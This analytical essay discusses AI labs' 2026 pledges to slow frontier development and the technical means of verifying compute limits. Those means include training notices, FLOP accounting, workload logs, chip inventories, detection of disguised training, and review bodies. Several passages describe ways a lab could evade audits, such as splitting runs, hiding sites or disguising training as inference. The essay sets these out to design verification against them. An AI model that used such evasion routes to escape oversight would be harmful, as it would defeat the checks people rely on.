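*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. Amodei gives two reasons for writing it. He thinks AI has been improving much faster since the summer because it helps to build its successors, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He wants progress slow enough for safety work to keep up, but does not propose halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

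His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support because of competition law. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

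Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier", and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators. Musk also expressed support, while President Trump was sceptical of a slowdown, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The companies readily matched a promise about access, but neither offered to slow its training if the other did.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's xAI earlier in the year, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each board. When administration officials met the companies on 3 December, they set dates for some of this work, which CNA lists:

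| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced how it will set up controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim) |

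These deadlines are useful because anyone can see whether a company has announced a process or named an auditor. But a company can meet all of them while training as fast as it likes. The Accord would help a compute-restraint pledge mainly by providing auditors who could later check a limit if the companies agreed on one.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Amodei's second essay came out on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay.

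Anthropic's condition for ending the delay is vague. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It has also held back general releases of new frontier models and the full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. Moving staff may matter more than the six-week delay, since it slows capability work for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

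Smaller research runs continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time. A growing stock of chips could make up for more. If the postponed run needed 90 days on the chips available in November, it would take about 81 days when started six weeks later, assuming Anthropic's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales. The model would be finished 33 days late instead of 42. Anthropic could also use the additional chips for a larger run, because it has delayed the start but not capped the size.

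The second measure is a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Alignment, safety and security research is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the law should require more than his company does. He proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself, starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he gives no values for these thresholds.

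### OpenAI's flexible limits

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing). Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a great deal, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

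OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests, and will publish its own progress on this measure. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admits that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One likely difference is how they divide text into pieces. If a model has a perplexity of 4 on a passage of 1,000 pieces, it is on average as uncertain about each piece as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Another lab's model might predict the passage equally well, giving it the same overall probability, but have a perplexity of 16 because it divides the passage into 500 longer pieces. A shared limit would therefore need a common formula and set of test passages, which the labs would have to keep out of their training data.

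UA.News points out that the proposal gives governments no role and sets no consequences for a company that breaks the rules. The proposal also gives no figure for the first threshold, and OpenAI has not promised to hold back in the meantime. It is therefore a less concrete pledge than Anthropic's delay, but it covers common standards, which Anthropic's voluntary steps do not. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals apply comparable standards, and says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

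### How the promises score on the five clauses

| Promise | Subscription threshold | Prior notice | Provisional unilateral action | Review body | Expiry clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No | No, seven companies signed together | No | No date; they last until law covers the same issues |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | No | No, 16 companies signed together | No, each company judges itself | No |
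| OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise | No | No | Yes, if a trustworthy rival is close to success | No | No |
| Anthropic's scaling policy 3.0 | No | No | Yes, while it has a significant lead | No, Anthropic judges its own lead | No date; the delay ends with the lead |
| Anthropic's June 2026 offer | Yes, every rival | Left open | No | Left open | Left open |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | No | Yes | No, OpenAI decided when to restart | No date; it ended after security repairs |
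| White House Accord | No | No | No, six companies signed together | Partly; auditors and board committees | Dates for starting only |
| Anthropic's delay | No | Partly; it named the month | Yes | No, Anthropic decides | Partly; January, but extendable |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | No | Yes | No | 14 days per model; no end date for the rule |
| OpenAI's flexible limits | Left open | Left open | No | Left open | Left open |

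The June row relies on the description of that offer by Tech Trenches.

Labs have either held back on their own without asking for anything specific in return or made an offer so conditional that it has never taken effect. No lab has yet combined restraint of its own with a specific offer to rivals, for example by delaying a training run for six weeks and promising another six if two named rivals join. Such an offer would test whether the rivals want restraint or only say they do. It might also raise the competition-law problem that Amodei mentions.

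The labs have neglected prior notice more than any other clause, even though giving notice would burden them much less than pausing. No company in the table promises to tell anyone before it starts a large training run.

### Whether rivals matched any of it

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice attracts staff and customers until the others copy it. Evaluator access supports this idea, since OpenAI followed Anthropic quickly and the Accord then spread similar steps to other companies. This pattern also fits Osgood's theory of small, visible steps. But giving evaluators access doesn't weaken a lab's competitive position, so it is a poor test of whether labs would match a rival's sacrifice.

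There is less evidence that companies match a rival's delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, its rivals used the time to catch up. No lab is known to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's latest delay, although only a few days passed between the essay and the 3 December meeting.

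Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, although Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, presents it as a revelation. Tech Trenches found the disclosure in the prospectus's risk factors, which mention a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month". Rivals therefore had five weeks to respond before 30 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models during the autumn, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. These releases do not show what either company was training at the time, but they suggest that the delay had little visible effect on competition.

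### Whether outsiders could confirm it

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, though even this critic accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But it cannot show whether the run would have started on 1 November or 30 November, or whether a shortage of chips would have delayed it anyway.

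Khrushchev's objection that a halt may last only as long as the preparations for the next round can also be made against Anthropic. The company could have answered it by showing its schedule to an outside evaluator before deciding on the delay. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so an evaluator could in future compare a planned start date with the actual one. Amodei thinks embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any promise about pace.

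The 14-day wait would be harder to check. Most safety and capabilities research on a new model will look the same from outside, and Anthropic itself decides which is which. An auditor would have to know what the model was doing, where it was running and why. A ban on all internal research use for 14 days would be much easier to enforce, but it would also stop the safety work that the wait is supposed to make time for.

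### The charge that the steps are too weak

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's waiting period into the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. During each wait, a lab's researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A 60-day wait therefore delays superintelligence by about four months, while Amodei wants one or two years. Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. These figures depend on one model of a process that has not happened yet, but in general a wait does little if the previous model is nearly as good a researcher as the new one. To gain much more time, a lab would also have to limit how much compute the older model could use.

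Olle Häggström earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85 and says he wants the car to stop. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 12 weeks, even if every wait delayed progress by the full 14 days.

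In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of Amodei's legislative principles but doubts that they would be effective. He argues that a company could game its risk assessments, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators quite the access it promised. Amodei also promises to stop if Anthropic concludes that it cannot build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

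Amodei answers that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits would be lost or delayed. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given how close the American labs are. In the five-lab example, six weeks is about as long as the leader could freeze its run size before the second lab caught up. He also says the 14-day wait is an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen. He partly agrees with his critics about voluntary measures, since he thinks only a law can ensure that every company complies.

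The Straits Times reported that the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on 30 November, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss. This is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches notes. Even if the company lost little by the delay, the step would not be pointless, because Osgood's method depends on first steps that the party taking them can bear.

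### The charge that the rules protect incumbents

Other critics think the companies are asking for too much regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules written for labs with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out new competitors, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complains that Amodei has plans for aligning AI but not the officials who could shut it down. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping the rules to suit itself. The accusation gained force in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked.

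Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, let states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. These terms make it harder to argue that he wants to avoid responsibility. They do not fully answer Le Pogam, because a company that is small now may later need to train a frontier model. In another defence, summarised by UA.News, Alex Tabarrok, the economist who invented refund bonuses, argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in the open, before a public already wary of the companies.

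How far the charge applies to a compute-restraint pledge depends on the type of limit. Audits and licences take a larger share of a small lab's revenue than of a big lab's. A common ceiling on the size of training runs restricts the largest labs first. A cap on yearly growth would protect incumbents if it were measured from each lab's own starting point, because a small lab could then never catch up.

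## Technical studies of notice, measurement and verification

AI companies already have nearly all the information that a useful notice of a training run would contain. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what they could share. He argues that writing this information up would cost a small fraction of what the run costs, because a company needs the same information to plan the run.

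### What a notice should contain

| Item | How others could use it | Why a lab may not want to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Schedule evaluators | Rivals could guess the release date and try to beat it |
| Expected FLOP | Compare the run with a threshold | It reveals costs and likely performance |
| Outline of the training data | Look for risky content, such as biological sequences | Good data is a competitive advantage |
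| Expected capability | Prepare for new risks | It reveals likely performance |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the cluster | Confirm where the run takes place | It reveals costs and may attract attacks |
| Plans for monitoring, security and evaluation | Check later that the lab followed them | Security details could help attackers |

Belfield proposes that companies publish some of this and share the more sensitive parts only with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. For example, a company could say publicly that its security is adequate and explain the details in private. He thinks the location of the largest runs will be hard to hide anyway, because a one-gigawatt cluster is economical only for frontier training.

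The dates and the expected FLOP matter most in a pledge among rivals, and they are also what a competitor would most like to know. A third party could receive the notices first and tell the other labs only that a covered run is coming and that its declared size is below the ceiling.

Whoever receives the notice can check its parts against each other by estimating training compute in two ways. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the speed each sustains and the length of the run. The parameter-based method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is 6 FLOP per parameter per token (a piece of text).

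Suppose a lab in the five-lab pledge announces a run in month 12, when the ceiling is 2 × 10^27 FLOP. It plans to train a model with 3 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × (3 × 10^12) × 10^14 = 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. It also declares a cluster of 400,000 H100s for 130 days, which could supply about the same amount of compute at the chip speed assumed earlier. If the lab had reserved the cluster for 200 days, it would have almost 10^27 FLOP more than the declared run needs, and the other parties would have good reason to ask what the rest was for.

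The lab supplies both the hardware and the model figures, so a match between them shows only that the notice is internally consistent. An outsider can check the size of the cluster more easily than the size of the model, so the hardware figure is the better starting point for an inspection.

### How early, and how accurate

Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pretraining. By then a developer has to know roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, though not how capable the model will be. The EU AI Act requires notice within two weeks after a developer passes 10^25 FLOP or learns that it will. Erben and colleagues ask for more clarity about how certain a developer must be before that duty begins. A pledge could avoid this question by tying notice to a recorded event, such as the approval of the run's budget. If the pledge also required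 42 days' warning, as the Vienna Document does for military exercises, the developer would have to wait at least 42 days after the approval before starting the run.

An estimate of compute made before training will often be wrong, because hardware failures can force a lab to repeat work and a lab may train for longer if the model is still improving. Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pretraining because the model generates many answers to learn from, and the simple formula leaves out the compute used to generate them. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent.

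A 30 percent error would be large for the five-lab pledge. The run declared at 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP could turn out to use 2.3 × 10^27, well over the ceiling. To be sure of complying, a lab could declare no more than 1.54 × 10^27. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 30 percent increase takes about two months. It therefore seems better to apply the ceiling to the compute a lab has used and to treat the notice as a forecast that the lab must correct.

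Correcting the FLOP figure should be easy, since the lab can count as it goes. In the example, the run would take about two more weeks to get from the declared total to the ceiling. The pledge could require an update whenever the forecast rises by more than a tenth, the end date slips, or the lab moves to another cluster. Correcting the capability forecast is harder. Belfield notes that the relationships developers use to predict a model's performance are inexact, so companies need to watch for surprises during training. If a model reached a risk threshold that the notice had ruled out, the other parties would want to know immediately, even if the run was still far below the ceiling.

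### What counts toward the total

Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing a deployed model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. This broad rule makes it harder to leave compute out by relabeling it. Under a narrower rule, a lab might do more of its work in one model, use that model to write training data for a second, and report only the second.

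But a rule can also count too much compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards that are practical, hard to game and do not discourage responsible risk management. If safety tests used up part of a lab's allowance, the lab could train a larger model by testing less. It is therefore sensible to exclude tests that do not change the model.

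Any list of exclusions will need frequent revision. Erben and colleagues say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. They also had so little public information about how companies train models that they relied partly on informal conversations with employees.

Even a complete count of large training runs would miss the small experiments in which labs find better algorithms. If a pledge delays large runs but not this research, improvements accumulate and can produce a burst of progress when the runs resume. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a *software overhang*. Rivals might also steal the improvements before the runs resume. To prevent this, a pledge has to limit research compute as well, which requires someone to measure it.

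### From workload logs to a public report

Dean and Larsen's plan measures how a company uses all its chips. It begins with a database of every job, recording the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company adds the code and data, plus links to any other jobs and AI agents the job started, so an auditor can trace work from one experiment to the next. For a model answering customers, it adds which model ran, how much text it processed and whether any of that text will be used for training.

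The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. This step can change the result a great deal. A lab might have 800 old chips and 200 new ones, with each new chip as powerful as four old ones. If it uses all the new chips for capability research and the old ones for everything else, that research takes 20 percent of the chip-hours but half the computing power. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

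Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work, broadly defined, and other work. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give two illustrative allocations, one for a company at full speed and one for a company that has slowed down:

| Use | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
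| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capability share is the sum of the first two rows, and the company reduces it from 66 to 20 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, which would help pay for the slowdown.

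The company publishes its allocation along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it has labelled as non-capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capability work, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. Somebody would still have to recognise the project as capability work, which the company could make harder by writing a bland description.

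An independent auditor then verifies the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. The second check requires an inventory of chips. Even rules that don't mention compute, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, need this inventory, because the new model could be running on unlisted chips.

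### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Dean and Larsen think this basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a strict limit would have much more reason to cheat than one that only reports its figures. They worry about executives who lie and about secret projects that executives do not know of. Some of the attacks they worry about most would not require a deliberate lie, such as staff classifying borderline projects in the company's favor or the company getting useful work done on someone else's chips.

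Dean and Larsen argue that with additional auditing measures, a company could keep the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. This is a projection for a proposed system, and nobody has measured the error rate by auditing a lab. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it. A lab could help test the figure by asking a few employees to hide a known amount of capability research and seeing how much the auditor found.

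Their headline figure of 6 percent could mean either percentage points of total compute or a relative error in the reported share. Suppose a lab pledges to spend no more than 20 percent of its compute on capability research and reports exactly 20 percent. If the error is 6 percentage points, the true share lies between 14 and 26 percent. If the error is relative, it is 6 percent of 20, or 1.2 points, so the true share lies between 18.8 and 21.2 percent.

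| Reported share | Highest true share, error of 6 points | Excess over the report | Highest true share, relative error of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 21.2% |
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 15.9% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% | 5.3% |

The percentage-point reading seems safer to plan for, because the compute an auditor misses is naturally measured as a share of total compute. On that reading, a lab would have to report at most 14 percent to be sure of staying below 20. The error also matters much more when the limit is strict. Under the AI Futures Project's compute floors, which leave 5 percent for capability research, a lab could do more than twice the capability research it was allowed and still pass its audit.

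Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They consider this delay too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to negotiate something stronger. The delay would presumably be shorter if the true share were 21 percent instead of 15.

### Methods that exist and methods still in development

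*How to Catch a GPU* groups verification methods by goal: preventing misuse at sites inspectors already monitor, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding existing hidden sites. Some methods are much closer to practical use than others.

| Method | Main purpose | What exists now | What is still in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Tracking new chips | Sales records and some export reports | Tracking every chip from the factory to its site |
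| Site inspection | Monitoring known sites | Visits and chip counts, if the host agrees | Proof of what the chips are computing |
| Power data | Finding and monitoring sites | Utility records of large, steady loads | Sensors that recognise training |
| On-chip mechanisms | Monitoring known sites | Some built-in security features | Chips that report or restrict their own work |
| Satellites | Finding sites | Detection of most sites above 10 megawatts | Detection of smaller or disguised sites |
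| Interviews and whistleblowers | All three | Conversations with staff and some legal protection | Good evidence on how often they expose a small secret project |

Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns the chips does not always establish where they are. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

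Governments are also creating new records through export controls. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute to Chinese companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026). Exporters can ship advanced chips to American-owned buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries without a licence if they report the shipments monthly. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether officials will enforce it.

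Power data is of limited use for identifying AI computing sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137. A site with 1,000 H100s has electricity use and cooling equipment much like those of a hospital or an office building.

### What firms could do within months

Labs that agree to admit one another's auditors can avoid most of these difficulties. They can start with notices, shared definitions, workload logs, chip inventories and regular reports, none of which needs new hardware. Auditors can compare the inventories with purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity bills, count chips during visits, and interview the people who run the clusters. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers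 can check today or in the near future.

The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify a compute allocation if the government imposed harsh penalties for lying. It would still prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. Companies making a voluntary pledge cannot impose those penalties on one another, so they need the auditors more.

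Hidden sites also matter less when the ceiling on run size is high. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out a concealed site with as many as 100,000 H100s. At the chip speed assumed earlier, such a site would need about 19 months to reach the pledge's month-12 ceiling of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, longer than the pledge lasts. Only a site near the upper limit of a million chips could reach it quickly, in about 58 days, and a company would struggle to hide a site that large from its own staff.

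A secret site with 100,000 H100s would be a serious problem for a limit on the share of compute a lab uses for research. A lab with a million declared H100s and a 20 percent limit may use 200,000 of them for capability research, so the secret site would increase its research compute by half. An auditor therefore needs a more complete inventory of chips to check a research share than to check only for enormous training runs.

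### What rival states would need

Two rival governments could not rely on each other's auditors, utilities or whistleblowers. Each would need evidence that the other could not fake, and each would worry that inspectors were spies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that the political chances of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it.

*How to Catch a GPU* describes a very demanding arrangement that it considers sufficient. Every AI chip would be in a monitored facility with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Sensors would measure power use and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips would check the chips' activity, and inspectors would rerun samples of declared work and compare the results. Operators would switch off any hardware that the inspectors could not verify. The paper covers only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial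 obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Much of the verification equipment is not ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Better tools would let states turn the chips back on for permitted work. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, fund research on verification, and develop ways for its intelligence agencies to monitor compute without the other side's help.

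Cheaper tools would also make a pause last longer in Gan's agreement game, where the cost of monitoring eventually outweighs the benefit of cooperating. A pledge among companies could let auditors learn to reconcile chip inventories with workload logs at a few willing labs. Governments could then build on a tested procedure, although they would have to replace the parts that depend on trust.

### Split runs and undeclared sites

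A lab can try to avoid a ceiling by dividing a large run into jobs that each look small. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that a cloud provider able to observe its customers' workloads could probably detect runs that a developer had split or modified to avoid regulation.

A pledge can make violations easier to detect by setting the limit per model and counting all the compute used to produce the final parameters, however many jobs that took. The pointers in Dean and Larsen's logs would help an auditor add this up. A lab that spreads its work over several cloud companies is harder to catch because each company sees only part of the work, so the auditor would need records from all of them.

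The best way to deal with undeclared sites depends on whether their chips are new or old. Once records track every new chip to its destination, a hidden site can grow only by stealing or diverting chips. Chips that are already hidden are harder to deal with. Joshua Clymer built a satellite-image classifier that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed every site below that size. The 10,000-chip figure for detection rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. For smaller sites, *How to Catch a GPU* suggests combining independent sources of information, including building permits, sales records and whistleblowers. However, small sites have fewer employees who could become informants.

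### Training disguised as inference

A lab could also claim that its chips are serving customers when they are actually training a model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an outsider could detect this from the current a chip draws. He placed a sensor around the supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. He then built a statistical model of permitted activity, using no examples of training, and tried five ways of hiding a training job.

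The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short intervals that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A practical system would probably have to look for alarms on many chips at once, because a real training run would set off many together.

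If the operator secretly trained a model during calibration, while Kimpson's system was learning to recognize permitted work, the system could miss later training. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the initial recording.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a way to make disguised training impractical rather than detect it. Chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering customers' requests. Limiting each chip's network traffic would leave enough bandwidth for inference but make training a model larger than today's extremely inefficient. The design also sends customers' requests to random groups of chips, which makes it harder to coordinate a distributed training run. The company is describing its own design, so an independent test would be worthwhile before anyone relies on it.

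A third method is to prove that declared inference took place. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that creates a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving one reply in a thousand, chosen at random by the auditor, would take about 7 percent more compute. But each proof covers only one reply, and the auditor would still need to know what every other chip was doing.

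None of these methods can show why a model is generating text. Reinforcement learning and the production of training data both involve a lot of inference, and a chip doing either looks much like one serving customers. To tell them apart, an auditor has to check the logs to see who requested the text and where it went. To enforce the AI Futures Project's proposed ban on buying AI-generated data, the auditor would also need access to the lab's contracts.

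### Inspection without giving away secrets

Detailed logs contain customers' messages, unreleased research and evidence of a lab's plans. Companies will not give these logs to a rival, and some have promised customers not to keep their messages. Dean and Larsen's database omits those customers' transcripts, which protects their privacy but means an auditor can check the work done for them less closely.

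*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the inspected company keeps its own records. Network devices capture evidence of what the chips are doing, and the verifier receives only a signed hash of it, a short code that would change if the data changed. Months later, the verifier can demand a random sample of the records and use the hash to check that nobody has altered them. The company enters the sample into a secure computing environment, which releases only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

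Random sampling keeps the burden low. If a secret run left traces in 300 records, a verifier who opened 1 percent of all records at random would have a 95 percent chance of opening at least one of those 300. This works only if the network devices capture all the traffic and the company has no second cluster without them.

The verifier also has to trust that the secure environment gives accurate answers, and the company has to trust that it reveals nothing else. For labs in one country, an auditing firm that both sides accept could run the environment. Two rival governments would have to inspect the equipment together before either relied on it, and would probably want to build it from simple parts that their own engineers could understand.

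## Review bodies: who decides that a condition is met

If an audit puts lab C's largest run at 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP and the ceiling is 2.0 × 10^27, somebody still has to decide whether to believe the figure, whether the excess counts as a breach of the pledge, and what the other labs may do about it. The 5 percent excess could easily be a measurement error.

### Four tasks and how they fail

A review body can find facts, judge compliance, adjust the limit, and decide whether to renew it or release labs from it. Finding facts takes people who can read workload logs, while labs will want to negotiate renewal themselves.

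| Task | If the body is split | If it is late | If one side has captured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Each lab believes the account that suits it | The facts arrive after the model is finished | False reports pass, and the pledge looks healthy |
| Judging compliance | The default rule decides the case | A breach goes unanswered | Friends go free, or rivals take the blame |
| Adjusting the limit | The old number stays and loosens as algorithms improve | The limit drifts, then changes abruptly | The limit suits the dominant lab |
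| Renewal or release | The pledge lapses or continues by default | Labs prepare to race in case it lapses | The pledge lasts as long as it suits the captor |

Capture of a review body does the most damage in fact-finding, because every other decision relies on the facts. If members split over adjusting the limit, the harm is much less, since a slightly outdated limit still restrains the labs for a few months.

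### How the ozone treaty divides the work

Under the Montreal Protocol, different groups assess the evidence, review compliance and make decisions. At least every four years, expert panels report on the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. They advise but do not set limits. A committee of ten countries examines cases in which a country has missed its target, and a country under examination may not help write the recommendation about itself. The meeting of all the parties then decides.

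A country that wants to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered must circulate its proposal at least six months before a meeting, where the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change. That majority originally also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, but it now has to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it.

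Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that countries must ratify. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to both faster cuts in CFCs and controls on new chemicals. The faster cuts took effect after about eight months, and the controls on new chemicals after more than two years.

If the pledge copied the two six-month waits unchanged, they would use up a year of its 18 months. It would also be hard to persuade A to accept the voting rule. A two-thirds majority of five labs is four, and any four hold at least 70 percent of compute, so the other four labs could lower the ceiling against A's will. A might accept such votes if the text set a range within which the ceiling could move.

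The protocol's fact-finding relies heavily on countries' own reports. In 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Measurements that no party controlled showed that the reports were wrong, but only after about six years. That delay was tolerable for protecting the ozone layer, but a compute pledge would have expired long before the error was found.

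### A commission without a vote

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about the first nuclear arms treaties between them. Each government sent a commissioner, the sessions were private, and the commission could act only if both sides agreed.

This worked fairly well for misunderstandings and minor lapses. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that covered American missile silos during construction work, and the United States changed its practice. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted it was behind in dismantling some old missile launchers and agreed to finish.

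The commission could not settle the dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. This one stood deep inside the Soviet Union and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two sides argued for six years, until the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty.

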